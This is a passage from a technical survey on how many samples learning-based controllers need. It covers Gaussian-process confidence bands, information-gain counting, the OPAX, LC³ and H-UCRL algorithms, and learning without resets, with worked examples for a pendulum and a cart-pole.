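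Suppose two parameters have weights of 100 and 1 in $M$, and each sample measures one of them with the same signal. Dividing $N$ samples equally gives a trace of $202/N$. The best division takes ten samples of the important parameter for each sample of the other and gives $121/N$, which is 40% lower. The benefit is much larger if an unimportant parameter is also hard to measure. If the second parameter has weight 0 and a signal ten times weaker than the first, a learner that equalises the eigenvalues uses 99% of its samples on the second parameter. It needs about 100 times as much data to reach the same excess cost as a learner that ignores that parameter.

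Saving samples this way has drawbacks. The matrix $M$ depends on the true parameters, so the learner has to find out which parameters matter while it is still estimating them. The resulting model suits one cost function, and a new task may require new data. The excess cost of the final controller also excludes the cost incurred during exploration, which regret bounds for the same class of models include.

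All of this assumes known features and a model that is linear in its parameters. *Active Learning for Control-Oriented Identification of Nonlinear Systems* (Lee, Ziemann, Pappas and Matni, 2024) allows the dynamics to depend non-linearly on the parameters. Least squares then generally has no closed-form solution, and its loss may have several local minima. The derivative of $f$ with respect to the parameters replaces the feature vector, but this derivative depends on the unknown parameters. For example, if the dynamics contain the term $\sin(\theta q)$, the derivative is $q\cos(\theta q)$. A measurement at $q = \pi/2$ gives no first-order information about $\theta$ if $\theta = 1$ but is highly informative if $\theta = 2$, so a learner needs a rough estimate of $\theta$ before it can plan where to measure.

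## How are samples counted when the form of the dynamics is unknown?

The bounds for known features all contain the number of features. When the features are unknown, that number isn't available, and a flexible model may have as many adjustable parameters as there are data. The usual approach is to assume that the unknown function is smooth in a precise sense and fit a Gaussian process (GP). The number of features is then replaced by the information gain, which is the most one can learn about the function from $n$ noisy measurements.

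Below, $z$ is the state and input combined into a point in $D$ dimensions, and $f$ is one coordinate of the next state. If the state has several coordinates, the learner fits a separate GP to each.

### Kernels and the RKHS norm

A kernel $k(z,z')$ measures how similar two points are. The most common one is the RBF kernel (also called squared exponential), $k(z,z') = e^{-\lVert z-z'\rVert^2/(2\ell^2)}$. It equals 1 when the points coincide, 0.61 when they are one length scale $\ell$ apart, and 0.01 at three length scales. The linear kernel $z^\top z'$ produces linear functions. Matérn kernels look much like the RBF kernel but have a parameter $\nu$ that controls smoothness. A small $\nu$ allows rough functions, and as $\nu \to \infty$ the kernel becomes the RBF kernel.

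Every kernel defines a class of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). The class contains all weighted sums $f(z) = \sum_i a_i k(z_i,z)$ and their limits, and the RKHS norm of such a sum is

$$\lVert f\rVert_k = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{i,j} a_i a_j k(z_i,z_j)}.$$

For the linear kernel, $f(z) = \theta^\top z$ and the norm is the length of $\theta$. For the RBF kernel, the norm limits both the height and the steepness of $f$, which can change by at most $\lVert f\rVert_k\, r/\ell$ over a distance $r$. A function that falls from 1 to −1 within one length scale has a norm of at least 2.25, or at least 20 if it falls within a tenth of a length scale. The theorems assume that the norm is at most $B$, that the learner knows $B$, and that $k(z,z) \le 1$ everywhere.

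### Mean, uncertainty and information

Suppose the learner has measured $f$ at $z_1,\dots,z_n$, with noise of scale $\sigma$, and collected the results in a vector $y$. Let $K_n$ be the matrix of kernel values between these points and $k_n(z)$ the vector of kernel values between them and a new point $z$. The GP then gives a mean and an uncertainty at $z$:

$$\mu_n(z) = k_n(z)^\top(K_n+\sigma^2I)^{-1}y,$$
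$$\sigma_n^2(z) = k(z,z) - k_n(z)^\top(K_n+\sigma^2I)^{-1}k_n(z).$$

With no data, the RBF kernel gives mean 0 and uncertainty 1 everywhere. After one measurement with $\sigma = 0.1$, the uncertainty is about 0.1 at the measured point, 0.14 a tenth of a length scale away and 0.80 one length scale away. Three length scales away, it is still almost exactly 1.

The measured values $y$ don't appear in the second formula, so a learner can calculate how much a measurement would reduce its uncertainty before taking the measurement.

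This also makes information easy to calculate. The entropy of the next measurement depends on its total variance, $\sigma^2 + \sigma_{i-1}^2(z_i)$. Subtracting the entropy of the noise leaves what the measurement reveals about $f$, and adding up over all measurements gives

$$I_n = \frac12\sum_{i=1}^n \ln\left(1+\frac{\sigma_{i-1}^2(z_i)}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$, a measurement contributes 2.3 units where the uncertainty is 1, 0.35 where it equals the noise, and only 0.005 where it is a tenth of the noise. The information gain $\gamma_n$ is the largest value of $I_n$ over all choices of $n$ points. It depends on the kernel, the region and the noise level but not on $f$, so one can bound it before collecting any data.

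### A band that holds everywhere and at all times

A Bayesian would treat $f$ as a random draw from the Gaussian process. The theorems here make no such assumption. They take $f$ to be a fixed function with norm at most $B$, and use the GP formulas to build a confidence band around $\mu_n$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|f(z)-\mu_{n-1}(z)| \le \sqrt{\beta_n}\,\sigma_{n-1}(z) \quad\text{for every } z \text{ and every } n\ge1.$$

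The probability applies to the whole run. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*, use the scaling

$$\sqrt{\beta_n} = B + 4\sigma\sqrt{\gamma_n+1+\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

The first term covers the error the model makes because it starts from a mean of zero. Before any data, $f$ can be as large as $B$, so the band has to be that wide. The second term covers noise. It contains $\gamma_n$ because the learner chooses its points based on earlier noisy measurements, and noise can mislead it in more ways when the function has more room to vary.

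The confidence width $w_n$ is the gap between the upper and lower edges, $2\sqrt{\beta_n}\,\sigma_n$. Since $\beta_n$ grows, the band could widen at a point far from any new data. Prajapat and colleagues prevent this by keeping the highest lower edge and the lowest upper edge found so far, which is valid because all the bands hold at once.

### The counting argument

Suppose the learner may measure at any point where the width is at least $\varepsilon$, and stops when no such point is left. The following proof bounds the number of measurements it can make.

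The width before measurement $n$ satisfies $w_{n-1}^2(z_n) \le 4\beta_n\sigma_{n-1}^2(z_n)$. To connect this with information, write $s = \sigma_{n-1}^2(z_n)/\sigma^2$, which lies between 0 and $\sigma^{-2}$ because the uncertainty never exceeds 1. The logarithm is concave, so on this interval

$$s \le \frac{\sigma^{-2}}{\ln(1+\sigma^{-2})}\,\ln(1+s).$$

Multiplying by $4\beta_n\sigma^2$ gives

$$w_{n-1}^2(z_n) \le C\beta_n\cdot\tfrac12\ln\left(1+\frac{\sigma_{n-1}^2(z_n)}{\sigma^2}\right), \qquad C = \frac{8}{\ln(1+\sigma^{-2})}.$$

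The right-hand side is now $C\beta_n$ times the information from measurement $n$. Summing over all $n$ measurements, and using the fact that $\beta_n$ never decreases, yields

$$n\,\varepsilon^2 \le \sum_{i=1}^n w_{i-1}^2(z_i) \le C\beta_n I_n \le C\beta_n\gamma_n.$$

The left-hand inequality holds because every permitted measurement adds at least $\varepsilon^2$ to the sum. The learner must therefore stop by the largest $n$ for which

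$$\frac{n}{\beta_n\gamma_n} \le \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

When it stops, the band is narrower than $\varepsilon$ at every point where it was allowed to measure.

A largest $n$ exists for every $\varepsilon$ only if $\beta_n\gamma_n$ grows more slowly than $n$. In the extreme case where the kernel is zero between any two different points, a measurement at one point gives no information about any other. Each new point then adds the same 2.3 units, so $\gamma_n$ is proportional to $n$. The inequality holds for every $n$, and the argument gives no limit on $n$.

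The argument works whichever permitted point the learner measures. Prajapat and colleagues note that earlier analyses required it to measure where its uncertainty was largest, which is a problem for dynamical systems because a drone or a car can't jump to that point. It also matters for these systems that the sample count doesn't depend on how finely the space is divided into a grid, unlike in those earlier analyses.

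The 2024 paper applies this count to an unknown safety constraint of a system with known dynamics. The 2025 paper by Prajapat and colleagues applies it to unknown dynamics. Their learner updates its model only once per planned trajectory, so the constant becomes $8H/\ln(1+H\sigma^{-2})$, and $\gamma_n$ has to cover all the measurements from $n$ trajectories. For $H = 20$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the constant is 21, compared with 1.7 when the learner updates after every measurement.

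### A worked example

One example is the linear kernel in two dimensions, with $z$ in the unit disc, $\sigma = 0.1$, $B = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$. The unknown function is $\theta^\top z$, which has two unknown parameters. The constant $C$ is $8/\ln 101 \approx 1.73$. The information is largest when the measurements cover both directions equally, which gives $\gamma_n \le \ln(1+50n)$.

For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $n/(\beta_n\gamma_n)$ first reaches the limit of about 173 at $n = 17{,}003$, where $\gamma_n$ is 13.65 and $\beta_n$ is 7.18. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the same calculation gives $n = 79{,}848$. Halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the count by 4.7 rather than 4 because $\beta_n$ and $\gamma_n$ grow with $n$.

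However, the confidence scaling $\sqrt{\beta_n}$ includes an extra factor $\sigma$, which makes the band too narrow when $\sigma$ is small, because the uncertainty $\sigma_n$ already shrinks with the noise. If the learner measures five times along each axis and the noise is normal, the band is about 2.28 standard deviations wide on each side. The error in two dimensions exceeds this somewhere in the disc with probability of about $e^{-2.28^2/2}$, or 7%, which is more than the 5% that the theorem allows for all times together.

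The 2025 paper uses a scaling without this factor. For a single output it is at most

$$\sqrt{\beta_n} = B + \sqrt{2\gamma_n + 2\ln(1/\delta)},$$

and it raises the counts about eightfold.

On the other hand, the proof wastes a lot in the step that compares $s$ with $\ln(1+s)$. That inequality is exact only at the two ends of the interval. Most measurements happen at small $s$, where it overestimates by a factor of more than twenty. One can leave the step out and count information directly. Each permitted measurement reveals at least $\frac12\ln\big(1+\varepsilon^2/(4\sigma^2\beta_n)\big)$, and the total is at most $\gamma_n$, so

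$$n \le \frac{2\gamma_n}{\ln\big(1+\varepsilon^2/(4\sigma^2\beta_n)\big)}.$$

The table gives the resulting limits.

| Confidence scaling | Counting | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | $\varepsilon = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the factor $4\sigma$ | As in the theorem | 17,000 | 80,000 |
| With the factor $4\sigma$ | Direct | 520 | 2,500 |
| Without it | As in the theorem | 138,500 | 651,700 |
| Without it | Direct | 4,200 | 20,500 |

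These limits assume the least helpful choice of permitted points. A learner that alternates between two perpendicular unit vectors brings the width below 0.1 after 290 measurements, even with the wider band.

### Smoothness and dimension

The example has only two unknown numbers, so $\gamma_n$ grows slowly. For other kernels it can grow much faster. Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2023), in *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems*, list the following rates:

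| Kernel | Growth of $\gamma_n$ |
|---|---|
| Linear | $D\ln n$ |
| RBF | $(\ln n)^{D+1}$ |
| Matérn | $n^{D/(2\nu+D)}$, times a power of $\ln n$ |

What this means for the count follows by substitution. The derivation below ignores constants and logarithms. For large $n$, $\beta_n$ is proportional to $\gamma_n$, so the condition on $n/(\beta_n\gamma_n)$ becomes a condition on $n/\gamma_n^2$. More generally, suppose that a theorem needs $n/\gamma_n^m$ to grow without limit. For a Matérn kernel,

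$$\frac{n}{\gamma_n^m} \approx n^{1-mD/(2\nu+D)},$$

which grows only if $mD < 2\nu+D$. With $m = 2$ this means $D < 2\nu$, and the count is of order $\varepsilon^{-2(2\nu+D)/(2\nu-D)}$.

With the common choice $\nu = 5/2$, the number of samples for the pendulum, which has $D = 3$, grows as $\varepsilon^{-8}$, so halving the error takes 256 times as many samples. A cart-pole, a pole balanced on a moving cart, has four state variables and one input, so $D = 5$. The exponent of $n$ is then zero, and the argument gives no bound. Prajapat and colleagues call the growth condition "not restrictive" in both papers and name Matérn kernels among those that satisfy it, though they add that the kernel's eigenvalues must decay fast enough, which they do not for a cart-pole with $\nu = 5/2$.

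The confidence band causes the obstacle, and a known remedy is to regularise more strongly. A larger number $\lambda$ replaces $\sigma^2$ in the formulas for the mean and the uncertainty, so the model follows the data less closely. The noise term in $\sqrt{\beta_n}$ becomes $(\sigma/\sqrt\lambda)\sqrt{2\gamma_n+2\ln(1/\delta)}$, and $\gamma_n$, now computed with $\lambda$, falls to the order of $(n/\lambda)^{D/(2\nu+D)}$. If $\lambda$ is of order $n^{D/(2\nu+2D)}$, then $\beta_n$ stays bounded. The sum of squared widths is then of order $\lambda\gamma_n$, which is $n^{D/(\nu+D)}$. This grows more slowly than $n$ in every dimension, and the sample count becomes $\varepsilon^{-2(\nu+D)/\nu}$.

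| $D$, with $\nu = 5/2$ | Count with fixed $\sigma^2$ | Count with growing $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (pendulum) | $\varepsilon^{-8}$ | $\varepsilon^{-4.4}$ |
| 4 | $\varepsilon^{-18}$ | $\varepsilon^{-5.2}$ |
| 5 (cart-pole) | No bound | $\varepsilon^{-6}$ |

So a finite bound does exist for the cart-pole, but halving the error still takes 64 times as many samples.

The count for the RBF kernel is $\varepsilon^{-2}$ times logarithmic factors, which looks far better, but those factors are large. For $D = 3$ and a million samples, $(\ln n)^4$ is about 36,000, and the count contains the square of this number. Whether the bound is useful depends on constants that the rates leave out.

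The RBF kernel also requires a stronger assumption about the function. Its RKHS contains no nonzero constants or polynomials, nor the pendulum's $\sin q$, even on a short interval. Sums of RBF kernels can approximate the sine arbitrarily closely, but their norms grow without limit as the approximation improves, so the assumption fails for every finite $B$. The RKHS of a Matérn kernel does contain the sine on any bounded region. An engineer who wants the assumption to hold exactly for a pendulum may therefore have to accept the slower rate or choose a kernel that is periodic in the angle.

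### Planning towards uncertainty with OPAX

The counting argument assumes that the learner can reach a point with a large width. In a dynamical system, the learner has to steer there using the model it is trying to improve. Sukhija and colleagues propose an algorithm for this, OPAX (optimistic active exploration). Before each episode of $H$ steps, OPAX chooses a policy. It then runs the policy on the real system and refits the GP to all the data.

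Ideally, the policy would maximise the information that the next trajectory reveals about $f$. This is hard to compute, so OPAX maximises an upper bound instead. If $z_0,\dots,z_{H-1}$ are the points on the trajectory and the state has $d$ coordinates, the information is at most

$$\frac12\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\ln\left(1+\frac{\sigma_{n-1,j}^2(z_t)}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The proof first bounds the information by half the logarithm of a determinant, using the fact that the normal distribution has the highest entropy among all distributions with a given covariance. Hadamard's inequality then bounds the determinant by the product of the matrix's diagonal entries, so its logarithm is at most the sum of the logarithms of those entries.

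The formula resembles the one for $I_n$, except that the uncertainty stays fixed for the whole episode instead of being updated after every measurement. The sum therefore counts overlapping information twice. If a trajectory visits the same point twice, with uncertainty 1 and $\sigma = 0.1$, the sum is 4.6, although the two measurements together provide only 2.65. The sum is still a sensible objective because it is easy to compute and rewards visits to uncertain places, and when it goes to zero, the information does too.

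Evaluating the sum requires a prediction of where a policy will lead. The simplest approach is to trust the mean $\mu_{n-1}$. OPAX instead plans optimistically, with simulated dynamics

$$\hat x(t+1) = \mu_{n-1}(\hat z_t) + \sqrt{\beta_{n-1}}\,\sigma_{n-1}(\hat z_t)\,\eta(\hat x(t)) + w(t),$$

where $\hat z_t$ is the simulated state with the policy's input, and each coordinate of $\eta$ lies between −1 and 1. The planner chooses $\eta$ along with the policy, as if it were an additional set of inputs that could move the next state anywhere within the confidence band. For the pendulum, it has the motor torque and two imaginary inputs, one for the velocity and one for the angle. Only the torque goes to the real machine.

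If the confidence band holds, some choice of $\eta$ gives the true dynamics. The predicted value of the optimistic plan is therefore at least as high as the best exploration policy could achieve on the real system. This prediction may be too high. For example, a plan might take the pendulum over the top although the motor is too weak. But the imaginary inputs have an effect only where $\sigma_{n-1}$ is large, so the shortfall is at most proportional to the uncertainty along the real trajectory, where the learner has just collected data. Mania and colleagues similarly rely on the fact that, with known features, a failed plan yields an informative sample.

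### What the OPAX theorem promises

For Gaussian noise and dynamics with RKHS norm at most $B$, Sukhija and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, after $n$ episodes,

$$\max_\pi\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{z\in\tau_\pi}\ \frac12\sum_{j=1}^{d}\sigma_{n,j}^2(z)\right] \le O\left(\sqrt{\beta_n}\,H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{\gamma_n}{n}}\right).$$

Here $\tau_\pi$ is a random trajectory of policy $\pi$, and $\gamma_n$ covers all $nH$ measurements. The theorem bounds the expected remaining uncertainty along the trajectory of any policy, including policies the learner has never tried.

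The proof starts from the fact that uncertainty never increases. What the best policy could still find after $n$ episodes is therefore at most the average of what the best policy could have found in each episode. This average exceeds what OPAX found by at most the shortfall from optimistic planning, which is proportional to $\sqrt{\beta_n}$ times the uncertainties along OPAX's trajectories. The average of these uncertainties is at most the square root of their average square, and $\gamma_n$ bounds the sum of their squares, as in the counting argument.

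The bound on the squared uncertainty falls only as $1/\sqrt n$. Ignoring the growth of $\beta_n$ and $\gamma_n$, halving $\sigma_n$ therefore takes 16 times as many episodes, whereas halving the width in the counting argument takes four times as many samples. Doubling the horizon takes eight times as many episodes to keep the same bound, and each episode is twice as long. Converting $\sigma_n$ to an error in $f$ requires multiplying by $\sqrt{\beta_n}$. The theorem doesn't state its constants, so an engineer can't use it to work out how many episodes to plan for.

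It also bounds an expectation, so a highly uncertain state that even the most suitable policy reaches in only one episode in a thousand contributes a thousandth of its squared uncertainty. By Markov's inequality, if the expectation is 0.001, then at most 1% of any policy's trajectories contain a point where half the summed squared uncertainty exceeds 0.1.

Gaussian noise keeps the bound much smaller because it blurs the next state, so a small model error changes the distribution of next states only slightly. For general sub-Gaussian noise, Sukhija and colleagues have to use Lipschitz continuity instead, which allows trajectories that start close together to move apart exponentially. The factor $\sqrt{\beta_n}$ then becomes $(\sqrt{\beta_n})^H$. With $\sqrt{\beta_n} = 2.7$ and $H = 20$, that is about 400 million, so this version of the bound is useful only for very short episodes.

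With Gaussian noise, the right-hand side again goes to zero only if $\gamma_n^2/n$ does, which for Matérn kernels means $D < 2\nu$. For models other than GPs, such as Bayesian neural networks, Sukhija and colleagues prove a similar theorem with a general measure of model complexity in place of $\gamma_n$. They assume that the network's error bars are correct everywhere and at all times, and say that bounding the complexity in the worst case is an open problem.

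A further result concerns tasks that the learner did not know about while it explored. Given any bounded, positive cost, the learner picks the policy with the lowest cost under the least favourable $\eta$. This policy's cost is within order $\varepsilon$ of the optimum once

$$\beta_n^{3/4}\,H^{11/4}\left(\frac{\gamma_n}{n}\right)^{1/4} \le \varepsilon.$$

Solving for $n$, again ignoring $\beta_n$ and $\gamma_n$, gives a number of episodes proportional to $H^{11}/\varepsilon^4$, so doubling the horizon multiplies the number of episodes by about 2,000. Since $\beta_n$ grows like $\gamma_n$, the condition also requires $\gamma_n^4/n$ to go to zero. By the Matérn calculation with $m = 4$, this requires $3D < 2\nu$. For the pendulum, $\nu$ must exceed 9/2, so the usual choice of 5/2 isn't smooth enough for this result, though it satisfies the condition for the theorem on uncertainty.

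## What can be guaranteed about performance while learning?

OPAX explores before it has a task, so its bounds don't account for poor performance during exploration. When a learner has a task from the start, every poor trial may matter. Regret bounds limit the total loss from these trials, and they don't require the model to become accurate everywhere.

Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of an episode under policy $\pi$, and let $J^*$ be the cost of the best policy in some class. If the learner runs policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n$, its regret is

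$$R_n = \sum_{i=1}^n \big(J(\pi_i) - J^*\big).$$

### From regret to a number of samples

If a theorem bounds the regret after $N$ samples by $CN^a$ with $a<1$, the average regret per sample is at most $CN^{a-1}$. This is no more than $\varepsilon$ once $N \ge (C/\varepsilon)^{1/(1-a)}$.

| Growth of regret | Samples for average loss $\varepsilon$ | With $C=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| $N^{1/2}$ | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | 10,000 |
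| $N^{2/3}$ | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | 1 million |
| $N^{7/9}$ | $\varepsilon^{-4.5}$ | 1 billion |

The average regret covers the whole run, including the bad start. An engineer who wants a single policy can pick one of the $n$ episodes at random and keep its policy, whose expected loss equals the average regret. Many regret theorems bound only the expected regret and contain no failure probability $\delta$. Since no term of $R_n$ is negative, Markov's inequality converts such a bound into one that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. For regret of order $\sqrt n$, this multiplies the number of episodes needed to guarantee the same average regret by $1/\delta^2$, which is 400 for $\delta = 0.05$.

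A learner can have low regret without having identified the dynamics. In the system whose matrix $A_2$ matters only when the state's norm exceeds 3/2, suppose the cost is the norm of the state. The system starts at zero and has no noise, so an input of zero is optimal. A learner that always applies this input has zero regret, but its data contain no information about $A_2$. A learner that keeps exploring, and so adds 0.1 to the cost at each step, may identify all the dynamics, but its regret grows as $0.1N$ and its average loss never improves.

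### Optimism with known features

*Information Theoretic Regret Bounds for Online Nonlinear Control* (Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) studies the model $A\phi(x,u)$ of Mania and colleagues with Gaussian noise. Its algorithm, LC³, keeps a confidence region around a regularised least-squares estimate of $A$. Before each episode, LC³ searches all policies in the class and all matrices in the region for the pair with the lowest predicted cost. It then runs that policy from a fixed starting state $x_0$ and updates the region.

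With probability close to one, the true matrix lies in the region, so the predicted cost is at most $J^*$. The loss in an episode is therefore at most the gap between the policy's real cost and its predicted cost. If $\hat A$ is the chosen matrix, a lemma limits this gap to

$$\sqrt{HV}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\min\left\{\frac{\lVert(A-\hat A)\phi(x(t),u(t))\rVert^2}{\sigma^2},\,1\right\}},$$

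where $V$ is the largest mean square of an episode's total cost under any policy. The expectation runs over the real trajectory, so model errors in places the policy doesn't visit have no effect. As with OPAX, a failed plan therefore yields useful data, and the information gain limits how often plans can fail.

The resulting theorem is

$$\mathbb{E}[R_n] \le C\sqrt{2\gamma_n\,(2\gamma_n + d + \ln n + H)\,V H n}, \qquad C \le 20,$$

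with $\gamma_n$ computed for all $nH$ transitions and for features scaled by the norm of $A$. The dimension of the feature space doesn't appear, and it can be infinite. For $k$ bounded features, costs between 0 and 1 per step, and $k + d \ge H$, the regret is of order $\sqrt{k(k+d)H^3n}$, up to logarithms. The number of episodes for a loss of $\varepsilon$ per episode then grows as $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. OPAX needs a number proportional to $H^{11}/\varepsilon^4$, though its guarantee covers tasks that the learner did not know while exploring.

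For the pendulum, $k = 3$, $d = 2$ and $H = 20$. The general form applies because $H$ exceeds $k+d$. Reaching an average loss of 0.1 per step takes about 224,000 episodes, or 4.5 million transitions, ignoring $C$ and the logarithm in $\gamma_n$. The count grows as $C^2$, so including $C$ could multiply it by up to 400.

LC³ doesn't require smooth features or the ability to reach every direction in feature space, both of which Mania and colleagues assume. However, it relies on Gaussian noise to mask small model errors, as OPAX's main bound does. LC³'s bound grows only logarithmically as $\sigma$ shrinks, but it becomes infinite without noise. LC³ also needs an oracle for the joint search over policies and matrices, which is NP-hard in general.

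In their experiments, Kakade and colleagues replaced this search with Thompson sampling, which draws one plausible model at random and plans as if it were correct. In a maze, this learner first reached the goal after 25 episodes on average, while a random walk and a planner without deliberate exploration did not reach it within 50. A simulated robot hand learned to pick up a ball within ten attempts when the features came from six physics simulators, each set up with a different guess about the ball. It made no progress with random features, so the assumption of known features mattered a great deal.

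The theorem uses resets in its assumption on $V$, which has to be finite only for episodes that start at $x_0$. Without resets, a bad policy can leave the system in a state that the comparison policy would never have reached and from which every later policy does badly. Kakade and colleagues left this single-trajectory case open. *NeoRL* (2024) later gave a regret bound of order $\gamma_N\sqrt N$ for Gaussian process dynamics without resets, where regret is measured against the best long-run average cost.

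### Optimism with a Gaussian process

*Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* (Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2020) made the optimistic search practical with an algorithm called H-UCRL. It uses the same imaginary inputs as OPAX, so an ordinary planner can carry out the search, but it plans for the task's reward rather than for information.

Swinging up a pendulum when torque is penalised is an example of a task where optimistic planning helps. A greedy learner averages over its uncertainty, so the expected reward for swinging up is smaller than the torque penalty, and it leaves the pendulum hanging. H-UCRL plans for the best outcome its model allows, so it tries the swing-up and learns to complete it.

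Curi and colleagues prove that regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes for GP models, again with a reset after every episode. They assume Lipschitz dynamics and sub-Gaussian noise. For such noise, a direct argument follows the distance $e_h$ between the imagined and the real state after $h$ steps. For a one-dimensional state,

$$e_{h+1} \le \big(L + 2\sqrt{\beta_n}\,L_\sigma\big)\,e_h + 2\sqrt{\beta_n}\,\sigma_{n-1}(z_h),$$

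where $z_h$ is the real state and input, and $L$ and $L_\sigma$ are the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics and of the model's uncertainty under the policy. Write $c$ for the factor in front of $e_h$. Summing over steps and episodes gives regret of order at most $c^H\sqrt{n\beta_n\gamma_n}$, up to powers of $H$.

The regret bound contains the factor $c^H$, so it grows exponentially with the horizon $H$, as it does for OPAX with such noise. With $L = L_\sigma = 1$ and $\sqrt{\beta_n} = 2.7$, $c$ is 6.4, and $c^H$ is about 11,000 for $H = 5$ and $10^{16}$ for $H = 20$. The bound also depends on the dimension, both through $\gamma_n$ and through $c$, because $\beta_n$ grows with $\gamma_n$. For the RBF kernel, the average regret still goes to zero. For a Matérn kernel with the usual confidence band, the bound on average regret goes to zero only if $2\nu$ exceeds roughly $HD$. For the pendulum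 with $H = 20$, $HD$ is 60.

### Learning without resets

At the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, Muehlebach and colleagues presented a method that learns from a single unbroken trajectory and does not use optimism. In its simplest version, the learner has $m$ candidate models and a policy designed for each. It gives each candidate $f_i$ a score $s_i$, the sum of its squared prediction errors so far, with less weight on steps with very large states or inputs. Every $M$ steps, it draws a candidate with probability proportional to $e^{-rs_i}$, where $r$ is a learning rate. With $r = 10$, a candidate whose score is 1 higher than another's is about 22,000 times less likely to be drawn. The learner follows the chosen candidate's policy for the next $M$ steps and adds Gaussian noise to every input.

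The noise provides the exploration, and its variance falls roughly as $1/t$. This decay is slow enough for the learner to find the right model. The probability of using a wrong model at step $t$ is at most $M^2/(t-M)^2$, so the learner uses wrong models for at most $3M$ steps in expectation, however long the run. The decay also keeps the control cost added by exploration low, because small input noise adds cost in proportion to its variance, and the variances add up to a multiple of $\ln N$.

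Regret here is the expected total cost minus $N\bar\ell$, where $\bar\ell$ is the long-run average cost of the policy designed for the true dynamics. With $d_u$ input dimensions and a number $\Delta$ that measures how easily the data separate the candidates, the regret is of order

$$\frac{d_u(\ln N + \ln m)}{\Delta}.$$

Going from 10 candidates to 10,000 only quadruples the term with $m$.

A continuous class of models contains infinitely many candidates, so the learner covers it with a finite set. The packing number $m(\varepsilon)$ is the largest number of functions in the class that all differ from one another by more than $\varepsilon$. In this subsection, $\varepsilon$ is this spacing and not the target for the average loss. Up to a term with $\ln N$, the regret is of order

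$$N\varepsilon^2 + \frac{d_u\ln m(\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The first term arises because even the best candidate may be wrong by $\varepsilon$. Near an optimal policy, a small policy error has only a second-order effect, so the loss in performance is about $\varepsilon^2$ per step. The second term is the performance lost to the input noise, which must be stronger to separate candidates that are closer together.

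For a model with $p$ parameters, such as a neural network, $p$ takes the place of $\ln m(\varepsilon)$. The two terms are equal when $\varepsilon^2 = \sqrt{d_up/N}$, which gives regret of order $\sqrt{d_uNp}$. With $p = 1{,}000$, $d_u = 2$ and a target of 0.1 for the average regret, ignoring constants,

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times1{,}000}{N}} = 0.1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad N = 200{,}000.$$

At 0.05 seconds per step this is just under three hours.

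If only a Lipschitz constant is known, $\ln m(\varepsilon)$ grows like $\varepsilon^{-D}$ on a bounded region. For the cart-pole, with $D = 5$, the regret is of order $N\varepsilon^2 + \varepsilon^{-7}$. The best spacing is $\varepsilon = N^{-1/9}$, so the regret grows as $N^{7/9}$ and the average regret per step falls as $N^{-2/9}$. Reaching an average of 0.01 takes $10^9$ steps, or about a year and a half of running time. Muehlebach and colleagues state that the regret grows as $N^{D/(D+2)}$, which would mean only $10^7$ steps, but minimising their bound gives $N^{7/9}$.

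### What the non-episodic bound assumes

Muehlebach and colleagues need several conditions on the systems and policies:

- The true dynamics belong to the class. They can relax this if one candidate is closest to the truth at every state and input.
- The dynamics and all candidate policies are Lipschitz, and the cost is smooth.
- The comparison policy keeps the system under control from any starting state. Formally, there is a smooth function $V(x)$, growing at least quadratically, such that $V(x) + \bar\ell$ is at least the cost of the next step plus the expected value of $V$ after it, apart from a term for the input noise. For continuous classes, a policy designed for a model within $\varepsilon$ of the truth may add only order $\varepsilon^2$ to the cost per step.
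- Input noise reveals differences between models (persistence of excitation). Over any $M$ steps, the mean squared difference between two models' predictions, with less weight on large states and inputs, is at least a constant times the noise variance times the squared distance between the models.

The comparison policy need not be optimal when the number of candidates is finite. For continuous classes, the natural way to meet the third condition is to use a policy that minimises the next cost plus the expected value of $V$.

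Persistence of excitation ensures that a learner with low regret also identifies the dynamics, but it is the hardest condition to meet. Two Lipschitz functions with constant $L$ can be equal except for a bump of height $h$ on one of them, and the bump can be as narrow as about $h/L$. As $h$ shrinks, the probability of visiting the bump within $M$ steps goes to zero, while the distance between the functions in the supremum norm is still $h$, and no fixed constant works for all such pairs. The assumption therefore fails for the class of all bounded Lipschitz functions, which Muehlebach and colleagues give as an example. The count of $10^9$ steps can apply only to a smaller class whose members differ in states the system visits.

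Learning without resets also makes the constants enormous. While the learner uses a wrong model, the system may become unstable, and the proof allows $V$ to grow by a factor of $1 + c_2$ at each such step, which adds a factor of $e^{3c_2M}$ to the bound. If all Lipschitz and smoothness constants are 1 and $M = 2$, then $c_2 = 38$ and this factor is about $10^{99}$. The counts above therefore describe only how the number of steps grows.

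The exploration noise is also a practical problem because its variance starts at order $p/\varepsilon^2$. In the example with 1,000 parameters, $\varepsilon^2$ is 0.1, so the first input perturbations have a standard deviation of about 100, again ignoring constants. A motor with limited torque can't produce such inputs, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the state stays inside a permitted region.

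Performance was much better in simulations. Muehlebach and colleagues gave the learner 500 candidate models of a pendulum on a cart, with masses and lengths off by up to 20%, and did not include the true model. The learner swung the pendulum up less than a second later than a controller that knew the true dynamics.

### Adding a safety condition

Luo, Sun and Kapoor (2022), in *Sample-efficient Safe Learning for Online Nonlinear Control with Control Barrier Functions*, join a regret bound like that of Kakade and colleagues to a safety condition. They write the dynamics as

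$$x(t+1) = \hat f(x(t),u(t)) + A\,\phi(x(t),u(t)) + w(t).$$

The learner knows the nominal model $\hat f$, the features $\phi$ and the covariance of the Gaussian noise. It has to learn only the matrix $A$, which determines the correction $A\phi$ to the nominal model. For a robot in wind, $\hat f$ describes how the robot moves in still air and $A\phi$ describes the effect of the wind.

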